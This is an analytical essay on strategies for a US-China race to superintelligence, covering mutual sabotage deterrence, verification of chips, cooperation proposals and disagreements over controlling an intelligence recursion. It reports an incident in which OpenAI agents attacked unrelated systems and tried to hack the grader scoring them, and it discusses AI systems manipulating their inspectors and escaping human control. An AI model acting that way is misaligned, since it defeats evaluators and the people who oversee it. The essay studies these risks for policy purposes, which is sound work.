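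In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Mazarr adds that AI development depends on hundreds of sites. He argues that neither country could destroy so many targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could use it to prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a determined state races anyway. Each act of sabotage shows that the state's rivals are serious. If those rivals threaten to sabotage only projects that use the most dangerous methods, developers have a reason to choose safer ones. A state that decides to protect its project must spend money and effort that could have gone into research, and if it also refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions. They doubt that any state would keep racing no matter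 how its rivals responded.

This reply is a partial concession, since a strategy that only slows a race does less than its name suggests. But delay matters more than the critics allow, because most estimates in 2026 put China three to nine months behind the United States, and a six-month delay could erase much or all of that lead. That would thwart a bid for dominance without destroying the project, although China might then pull ahead and become the next target.

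The RAND comparison also leaves out how little a state would have to give up under MAIM. A state that complies abandons recursion but keeps its chatbots, its scientific AI and the data centers that run them. If it raced instead, it could lose all of these to sabotage, which gives it a reason to comply. However, Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to keep dangerous projects separate from ordinary services, and the better that separation works, the less a racing state would lose to sabotage.

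The RAND researchers also object that the threat of sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defense against a state seeking total power. They add that norms change with strategy, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Their answer works if the target is seeking dominance, but less well if an American company is automating its research to beat another American company, which Beijing might mistake for a bid for dominance. The charge of coercion also has practical consequences. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that American politicians might refuse a settlement that was good for the country because it looked like giving in to blackmail.

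### Whether a saboteur would take the risk

In the same April 2025 article, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find it weaker at nearly every point. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress in AI is hard to interpret. Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly do terrible damage, but companies can recover from sabotage by rebuilding data centers or moving their training elsewhere. They also worry that governments won't be able to tell who carried out an attack.

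Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these standards apply to retaliation, not prevention. This answers the worry about attribution, but not the same article's stronger point that the target can retaliate too. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

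Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguous red lines with an example that makes this problem worse. They cite the same kind of American threat to show that a vague warning can prevent cyberattacks. If such a threat can protect the power grid, it might also deter China from sabotaging an American AI project.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also helps to explain why waiting could be so hard. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a state deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. With probability π, the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal and gains the attacker a prize worth *V*. Otherwise, the attacker suffers damage *D*. It also pays a fixed cost *I* either way, while waiting is worth about zero. The strike breaks even when

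π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0, or *V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With illustrative values of 100 for *D* and 1 for *I*, a prize worth about 12 justifies an attack that has a 90% chance of success. If the chance is 10%, the prize has to be worth 910. Submarines and mobile launchers keep that chance low, so leaders in a nuclear crisis can safely wait. The paper argues that waiting isn't safe in an AGI race, because the side that waits gets almost nothing if the leading side's AI obeys its makers, and shares in the disaster if it doesn't.

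Hendrycks and Khoja find comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful, and point out that it has survived even when reality didn't match its assumptions. They are right that MAIM doesn't need a second strike. But a second strike gives frightened leaders a reason to do nothing, and MAIM gives them no such reason.

Deterrence by sabotage depends heavily on whether China expects superintelligence to make the United States dominant. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons for doubt. AI may advance too steadily for anyone to get far ahead, China might steal the model, and nuclear forces might survive even against superintelligence. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), also thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent from superintelligence. Delaney imagines tiny drones trying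 to block missile launches, and expects dozens of warheads to remain usable even then.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. An unsigned comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, evidently by someone who worked on the original paper, adds that theft could count as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between rivals. That would give China a less violent option than destroying a data center. But a thief with a working copy can also use it to compete, so theft might prevent a monopoly without making anyone slow down.

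Deterrence depends more on what China believes about the technology than on whether those beliefs are correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and are unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over an activity that seems harmless. They might take that risk, as American leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. On this view, the threat of attack becomes credible only once the danger is obvious, when it may be too late for sabotage to work.

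Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

His figures also imply a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down. The standoff would then lead to a dangerous confrontation twice for every three times it worked as intended. These are one analyst's guesses, and he notes that the steps affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Still, they illustrate MAIM's central difficulty, which is that a threat serious enough to change American policy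 could also start a war.

### If data centers become harder to hack

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the risk of war would grow if better cyberdefenses left a would-be saboteur with only missiles. They expect that a leading AI project could use huge numbers of AIs to fix flaws in its software, and that AI surveillance would make covert sabotage harder. They also point out that even in wars between states with skilled hackers, few cyberattacks have had much effect.

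Even imperfect defenses could cause trouble if they kept one frightened state from breaking in, or from doing enough damage once inside. That state might then fire missiles at a data center because it wrongly believed its rival was training its best AI there.

AI's hacking ability is growing quickly, but it's unclear from this whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes AI as superhuman at many aspects of cybersecurity, with its capabilities doubling every five months. But finding flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders fix them. Defenders can search their own code before anyone attacks, though an attacker may need only one flaw that they missed.

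In government tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3, the best American models were much better at hacking. This suggests one reason to expect the defenders of a leading AI project to do well: the country with the most advanced AI, which MAIM most needs to deter, may also have the best tools to protect itself. But the tests measured only attack, and Chinese government hackers have tools besides Kimi K3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum considered it unknown in 2025 whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and these results don't settle the question.

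Hendrycks and Khoja see fortification, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as evidence of hostile intentions. But companies also have ordinary reasons to improve their security, such as keeping out criminals. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM would have to advise AI companies against seeking the highest level of cybersecurity. Few companies or governments would accept that advice as long as thieves could exploit the same weaknesses.

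Better software would remove some options for escalation, but physical sabotage would remain an option between a cyberattack and a missile strike. Delaney suggests that China could secretly hire criminals in the United States to cut fiber-optic cables or damage a data center's connection to the power grid. Guards and cameras at the site can't protect every mile of cable and power line.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a slower change that may be harder to counter. They expect better algorithms and better distributed training to eventually let developers do without giant data centers, leaving no single site whose loss could stop a project. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently, and Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim it could do more.

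### Whether any race would be as dangerous

Hendrycks and Khoja's most general reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer war if they lost hope of stealing or disrupting their rivals' best models.

Pointing out that the race is already dangerous is a fair answer to anyone who compares MAIM with a peaceful world without a race. But MAIM's supporters also want governments to announce threats, prepare attacks and leave their own data centers exposed, and the existing danger doesn't show that these measures would make the race safer.

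One problem is that MAIM requires leaders to take superintelligence very seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that complacency makes governments less careful about losing control of AI, but may also make them less likely to start a preventive war. Supporters of MAIM have to replace complacency with alarm, and Delaney says one policy they should favor is raising China's concern about a race.

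In RAND exercises, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required cutting short the government's normal procedures. Participants faced no real consequences, but the result suggests that belief in a first-mover advantage, MAIM's main premise, could leave less time to check whether an alarm is false.

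Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that deterrence itself could make AI harder to control, because countries that rely on AI to watch and threaten their rivals may train it to seek power. They admit that nations would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway, and that deterrence might give researchers more time to solve the problem. They can't say whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war, and nobody else in this exchange has shown which does.

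RAND researchers have since proposed nearly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse, hide and fortify its computers, and prepare its infrastructure and public services for AI-enabled attacks. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because nuclear deterrence was stable when neither side could gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

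Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a hidden, heavily fortified race would cause panic. Mazarr thinks such panic is unlikely because superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so neither country will face a single moment of total disadvantage. Anthropic's figures support him by showing a gradual rise with no obvious threshold, but they also show that much can change in six months.

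His plan is more attractive than MAIM if the main danger is a mistaken attack, but much less attractive if the danger is a recursion that its developers can't control. In that case, the defenses that keep out foreign saboteurs would also prevent other countries from shutting the recursion down.

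## When and on what terms to cooperate with China

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's group both want the rivalry over superintelligence to end in an agreement with Beijing. Aschenbrenner would offer one after the United States has effectively won, while Hendrycks and colleagues would bargain while each country can still sabotage the other's projects. A third camp, which includes MIRI, wants limits before any country races to build superintelligence or threatens sabotage. The timing determines how easily China could refuse an agreement and what it could do if the United States later broke its word.

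### An offer made after victory

*Situational Awareness* proposes that the US offer China noninterference and shared benefits in return for safety rules. Aschenbrenner expects China to accept these terms because its leaders would know they had lost the race.

Aschenbrenner takes the idea from nuclear nonproliferation. The United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs, and it backed the arrangement with its military power. He thinks no other approach has a record of success. But the arrangement worked mainly on countries that had no bomb. The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 let the Soviet Union keep its weapons, and China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, kept its own. So the precedent supports a deal with smaller countries better than one with America's main rival.

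The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer match, because the United States proposed it while it alone had the bomb. Under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy and inspect every country, and then the Americans would give up their weapons. The Soviets wanted the Americans to disarm first. They rejected the plan and tested their own bomb in 1949.

Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that in 1946 the United States had only a handful of bombs and couldn't dictate terms, whereas he expects the winner of an AI race to have an overwhelming advantage. Such an advantage would make China more likely to sign a deal, but it would also leave China with no way to enforce America's promise of noninterference.

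### Why Aschenbrenner expects cheating

Aschenbrenner has two arguments against an earlier agreement. One is that a government worried enough about superintelligence to want a safety treaty will also be tempted to cheat, because it will understand that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest.

His other argument concerns "breakout", a sudden dash for superintelligence by a state that had agreed to hold back. Arms control in the 1980s cut nuclear arsenals substantially but left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Suppose each side keeps 2,000 and one secretly builds 100 more. Each can still destroy the other, so the cheater gains almost nothing. If both had disarmed completely, the same 100 warheads would make the cheater the world's only nuclear power.

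Rapid technical change has a similar effect, because a small head start can grow into a large one before the other side catches up. Aschenbrenner cites the arms limits that followed the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, as examples of disarmament that reduced stability. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave.

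He thinks AI combines both dangers, because a lead of a few months might be decisive. Even a government content with the treaty might cheat for fear that its rival already was.

The argument depends on the premise that a lead of months would bring a large advantage. If AI improves gradually and a small lead brings only a small advantage, a secret project gains little and an agreement could survive some cheating. Aschenbrenner also limits his claim to the period around the arrival of superintelligence, so it is a weaker objection to an agreement made well before then.

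Suppose two countries have both stopped developing AI, and one secretly restarts with AI systems doing the research. How much it gains by cheating depends on how fast its project runs.

| Speed of the secret project | Time to gain six months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 6 months |
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 10 times | 18 days |
| 100 times | About 2 days |

The other country has the same amount of time to respond, which is less than three weeks at the tenfold speed that both Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's group use in their examples.

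### Whether the threat of sabotage solves the problem

Hendrycks and colleagues think treaties will fail "without the threat of force", which MAIM would supply. Without that threat, a country that discovers another cheating can only start racing too, after the other has a head start. If it can disable the cheater's secret project instead, it doesn't have to race, and each side has less reason to cheat out of fear that the other will.

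But the thousands of warheads protected each superpower even if it never discovered the other's cheating, whereas sabotage protects a country only if it finds the secret project in time. Trying mild measures first, as the escalation ladder is meant to allow, uses up some of the 18 days. A country could save time by planting malicious software in its rival's data centers beforehand, but the rival might see that as preparation for a first strike.

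The threat of sabotage reduces the incentive to break out of an agreement, but only if a breakout can be detected. Aschenbrenner also expects countries to want to disable one another's computing clusters, but he treats this as a cause of war rather than a way to enforce an agreement. Which view is right depends a good deal on what inspectors could detect.

### What verification would have to detect

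Inspectors would have to find the chips, work out what they were being used for, and judge whether researchers or AI systems had discovered a much better algorithm. Finding the chips is by far the easiest of these tasks, because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and the most powerful projects gather huge numbers of them in buildings that satellites can see.

A chip could also help prove where it is. Computers at known locations send it a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to identify most countries but not a building. They think a software update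 could add this capability to existing chips.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since someone on another continent could be running research on it remotely. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centers abroad, and the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

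| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centers | What the computers are doing |
| Location checks on chips | The country a chip is in | Customers who use it from abroad |
| Tamper-evident cameras | Whether declared chips are still in place | Chips nobody declared |
| Locks on chips | Attempts to train a model or link more chips without permission | Research on chips without the locks |
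| AI inspectors | Whether a project's code breaks the rules | Code the project hides from them |
| Evaluators inside companies | How developers train and test their models | Projects outside those companies |

The locks are more ambitious than location checks. A chip could be built to work only if it regularly received coded permission, to connect only to chips on an approved list, or to run finished models but not train new ones. An intelligence recursion would need many AIs doing research, and then chips to train their successors. Blocking training would interrupt the second step, but the AIs could keep looking for better algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues present these features as a supplement to inspections and export controls, and don't expect any of them to be perfectly secure.

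Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that would protect a lab's secrets by reporting only a verdict. Both governments would need to believe that nobody had altered the inspectors and that the code they read was the code in use. The inspectors would also have to resist manipulation by the AI systems they were examining.

That last requirement became less theoretical in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. An AI inspector would be in much the same position as that grader.

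Location checks are simpler and have support among people who want AI regulation, but Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists them as something advocates might ask for next, not as existing law.

The method that had gone furthest by late 2026 relies on human evaluators. Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check its training methods as well as its finished models. He compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. By November the evaluators had started work, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and a White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry.

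This is real inspection of a leading lab, but it is domestic and, so far, voluntary. Beijing has no obvious reason to trust evaluators invited by an American company. Washington would be very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors the access an employee has to the secrets that Aschenbrenner most wants to guard.

### Building superintelligence together, slowly

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff they describe to last for decades. They hope that countries will grow richer from ordinary AI, that this prosperity will ease tensions, and that the major powers will then allow an intelligence recursion to proceed slowly under joint supervision. The countries would negotiate how to share the benefits and would accept only a low risk of losing control. Besides inspections, the paper mentions joint off-switches that several countries could use together to shut down a dangerous project.

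According to the paper's Q&A, people would have to inspect the work meaningfully to keep AI capabilities from outrunning the safeguards, and this would greatly slow the recursion. The 10,000 AIs in the paper's earlier example, working at 100 times the human pace, would do as much research as a million people. If one inspector could follow the work of ten researchers, the project would need 100,000 inspectors to run at full speed.

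They leave open who would hold the model weights, which countries could order a halt, and what would happen if they disagreed. The risk of breakout would also be greatest during a supervised recursion. Each member might learn how to run a recursion, and one that secretly ran its own copy at full speed would get ahead of the joint project because the joint project was slow. A supervised recursion therefore needs better verification than the standoff that comes before it.

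Hendrycks and colleagues criticize the idea of an international consortium to build advanced AI, though their own plan ends with something similar. They compare such a consortium to the Baruch Plan, treat it as a variant of the monopoly strategy, and note that it has attracted little interest from policymakers. Their own consortium would come after years of mutual vulnerability and growing trust, whereas the United States offered the Baruch Plan to the Soviets when it already had the atomic bomb.

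### Stopping or slowing down first

MIRI thinks countries should cooperate without waiting for a standoff to produce trust. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the present course will probably end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The paper calls on governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal capacity to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and then to use it for an internationally agreed halt.

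This view weakens Aschenbrenner's first argument against a treaty. He assumes that leaders who take superintelligence seriously will see it as a prize. But if they expect it to escape control no matter who builds it, a government that cheats brings disaster on itself too. Suppose a government considers such a disaster ten times as bad as dominance would be good. It should break the treaty only if it thinks the chance of losing control is below one in 11, or about 9%. That threshold rises if the government thinks its rival is about to break the treaty anyway, and leaders who trust their own engineers may put the risk at only 2%. MIRI's treaty would be much easier to keep if governments shared MIRI's pessimism.

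Hendrycks and colleagues reject what they call a "voluntary moratorium," in which the major powers would stop developing AI either immediately or when tests found dangerous abilities such as hacking or operating without human help. They object that armed forces want those abilities, and that without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. The history of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention supports their objection, because the treaty had no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after signing it.

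The objection is sound against a voluntary pause, but few people in this debate propose one. Pause AI, which Astral Codex Ten describes as the most extreme organization calling for a pause, mainly wants an international one, enforced by a treaty that China would also sign. In 2023, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes as a last resort. A moratorium backed by force differs from MAIM mostly in setting the limit earlier, as Abecassis would. An earlier limit gives inspectors more time. It also requires armies to forgo abilities they don't yet have, which is probably easier than giving up existing ones.

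More than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a more modest request in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down before anyone had agreed to do so. This partly answers the objection that a treaty would be unenforceable without verification, since the tools for verification have to be built first.

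Amodei adopted the letter's phrase in September. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because the incident with OpenAI's agents convinced him that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

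His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order: evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. He says pacing does not mean halting, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants an understanding with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls on chips.

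Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing would provide this time without giving up America's lead. The measured lead in 2026 was only about three to nine months. Democratic countries would lose it if they slowed down by a year or two on their own, so most of the extra time would require an agreement with China or chip controls that slow China down too. The legislation he outlined in November includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Two such waits a year would add up to four to six months, which is the whole lead on the lower estimates.

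His plan therefore depends more on its last and hardest step than its order suggests. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Japan's departure from the naval treaty is an obvious parallel. Salib thinks Washington should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get an agreement that limits both countries. This puts him between the camps, because he shares the doubt of Hendrycks's group that goodwill will be enough but wants the threat to produce a negotiated slowdown.

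If that view of China is right, the same objection applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner's offer, which is designed to make China's second place permanent. It applies in a milder form to Amodei's policy, because Beijing would have to join a slowdown while the export controls he wants to keep were holding China back.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said the two countries needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A Fudan University commentary, *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), asked whether the leaders could get from a "procedural breakthrough"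 to practical cooperation and risk management.

Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators argued Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage after forming AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also predicted that further American restrictions would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the next round for November. The official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese government calls it AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.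 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use it. But the name doesn't show that they have begun to negotiate about the kind of superintelligence that worries Aschenbrenner or Hendrycks.

In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted each to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

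The channel could still be useful. If American agents attacked Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a prompt call could prevent that. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend crisis hotlines for similar reasons, though in connection with drones. A hotline wouldn't reveal a secret recursion, because a state that was cheating would not call.

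Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This resembles the American authors' shared concern about loss of control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

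Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention this, so the public evidence for it comes from one side. Such an agreement would fit the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which puts more weight on human approval for the gravest attacks than for every minor engagement. The same paper warns that supervision can shrink to an officer repeatedly clicking "accept". An inspector could not easily distinguish that from a considered decision.

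Xinhua's reports from May, September and November don't mention sabotaging AI projects or limiting how capable AI may become. The lack of any mention of sabotage is a gap for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues want each power's readiness to sabotage a bid for dominance to be common knowledge. Xi's wish to keep AI under human control doesn't commit him to a limit on capabilities, but it is compatible with one. His position at least leaves room for a halt or slowdown, and Trump's rejection of global rules is the more visible obstacle.

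The talks show that the two countries can cooperate on AI before either has won the race, and without an openly declared threat of sabotage. But neither has given up anything it would need in a race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent told CNBC that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could still buy under license, because China was trying to build its own. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and still had to settle import duties and the fate of a tariff truce.

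## The assumptions that separate the authors

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's group give opposite advice mainly because they disagree about how likely a race is to end in loss of control, whether a losing rival would give in or attack, and whether a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as loss of control.

### Controlling one AI and controlling a recursion

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls control of AI much smarter than people "an unsolved technical problem" but "a solvable problem". Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people start an intelligence recursion at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default", even with the best existing safeguards.

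Aschenbrenner's optimism rests on a two-stage plan he calls muddling through. Researchers would first learn to control systems somewhat smarter than themselves. They would then put millions of those systems to work on controlling their successors, so humans would not have to work out how to control superintelligence themselves.

He lists several methods for the first stage. Judging work is usually easier than doing it. For example, a paper that takes months to write takes a couple of hours to assess. An AI assistant could point a human reviewer to the one suspicious line in a million lines of code. Researchers could also read a model's reasoning while the model still writes it out in English, or build lie detectors that look for signs of deception inside the model.

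His favorite method is one he helped develop at OpenAI. He and his colleagues had a small model supervise a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI. They tested whether the larger model would learn the intended task, even on problems the smaller model could not solve. They found that the method closed some of the gap in performance between the two models, but not all of it.

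Aschenbrenner gives the first stage "a pretty reasonable shot" but worries much more about the second. He thinks AI could go from systems that current methods can control to systems that they can't in less than a year, and that the first serious failure anyone notices might already be a catastrophe. He therefore wants further defenses to limit the damage if alignment fails. Developers would cut the AI's data center off from outside networks, remove biology and chemistry from its training data, and perhaps use as much computing power to monitor the AIs as to run them.

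Hendrycks and colleagues recommend nearly the same precautions, including isolation, lie detectors, limits on hacking ability and AIs that check one another's code. They also think careful developers can keep individual AIs under reasonable control today. So the two camps mostly agree on which precautions to take, but disagree about how far anyone can trust those precautions once AI systems are designing their own successors.

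Hendrycks's group calls controlling a recursion a "wicked problem", a term from planning theory for a problem that changes as people work on it and has no clear test of success. They compare it to keeping a large institution true to its mission as its staff and circumstances change. Developers can't rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking the disaster they want to prevent. A country in a race would also be tempted to skip the human review that slows a recursion.

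A small disagreement about the risk at each step of a recursion can become a large one about the risk of the whole. The 100,000-fold gain in efficiency that Aschenbrenner imagines consists of five tenfold steps. If each step has a 98% chance of going well, the chance that all five do is about 90%. At 87% a step, it falls to about 50%. This assumes the steps are equally difficult, but both camps expect the later ones to be harder.

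The quotations also refer to different situations. Hendrycks's group is describing a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards. Aschenbrenner is optimistic on the assumption that progress is gradual, tests are rigorous and leaders are willing to delay, but in 2024 he doubted that any of these conditions would be met. He wrote, "We're counting way too much on luck here," and thought no AI lab had shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

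A lead of only two months would leave no time for such delays, so Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks's group might see similar risk in a race that close. They disagree about control largely because they disagree about whether America can get far enough ahead to avoid such a race.

### Whether a losing rival would submit or strike

Aschenbrenner expects China and other adversaries to realize that "their only option is to come to the table" once it is clear that the United States will win. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if a rival races toward a strategic monopoly, "states will not sit by quietly".

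Both predictions assume that China's government is rational and wants to survive. They differ over what China could do once it realized it was losing. If it could still disable American data centers, an attack might look better than surrender. But if the United States already had defenses built with superintelligence, China could do little except bargain. Aschenbrenner recognizes the danger of a first strike, and hopes the offer he proposes would come in time to prevent one.

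His offer addresses only one of China's reasons to attack. It commits America not to use superintelligence against China, but it can't guarantee that America will keep control of the superintelligence. So an author who is pessimistic about control has another reason to expect China to resist.

The prediction also depends on secrecy. Aschenbrenner wants labs secure enough to keep out Chinese intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is implausible, because that level of security could take years of intense effort and American companies would lose many of their foreign researchers. The remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated, and a rival might take the move as a sign that an attack was urgent. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who want to publish the weights on principle.

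If Hendrycks's group is right about security, China would see an American bid coming and could copy much of the work, which would give it time to attack and a better chance of catching up. If Aschenbrenner is right, China might not learn how far behind it was until it was too late to respond. The odds that the US wins and the odds that it is attacked therefore both depend on computer security.

### How bad a rival's victory would be

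Aschenbrenner writes that if America and its allies fail to win, "we risk it all". He says that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might behave responsibly with superintelligence. But he doesn't want to depend on its restraint because of its record, which includes the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of freedom in Hong Kong.

His argument is also about how long a mistake would last. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he wants societies to keep experimenting and correcting their errors. In a footnote to his chapter on alignment, he warns that authoritarian rulers with superintelligence might dominate for billions of years. On this view, a Chinese victory resembles loss of control in the most important respect, because nobody could undo either one.

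Hendrycks and colleagues also fear permanent tyranny, but they consider human extinction the worst outcome and warn that a race could give "the final victory not to any state, but to the AIs themselves".

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls this "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a somewhat better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and alliances. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI that did become powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

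That last question applies to China as well. A dictatorship can use superintelligence to rule forever only if the superintelligence obeys, so the outcome Aschenbrenner fears requires Chinese engineers to solve alignment. If alignment is very hard, China would be more likely to lose control of a superintelligence it built in a hurry than to use it for lasting tyranny. Lasting tyranny is the greater worry if alignment is fairly easy. Aschenbrenner's position is consistent here, because he considers alignment solvable and worries most about what people would do with an obedient AI.

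### "Better dead than Red"

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% risk of losing control. They explain this with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red," which meant that submitting to communism would be worse than risking nuclear war. They compare several countries taking such gambles to a global game of Russian roulette. If each country takes an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 19% with two countries and 41% with five.

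Arthur Compton's risk limit for the first atomic test was three in a million. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times that. Hendrycks's group wants governments to stay near Compton's figure, and it lists tolerance for the risk of human extinction among the things to measure in any intelligence recursion.

The figure has a weaker historical basis than their account suggests. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traces it to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. The physicists at Los Alamos had asked whether the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread. Emil Konopinski and his colleagues showed that it was unreasonable to expect this, but they gave no probability and no figures from which to derive one.

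Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Horgan recounts in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Bethe had also once written that Buck "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the number, because he apparently never corrected her. If so, the number shows how much risk he was willing to accept in wartime, but nobody had calculated that the real risk was just below it.

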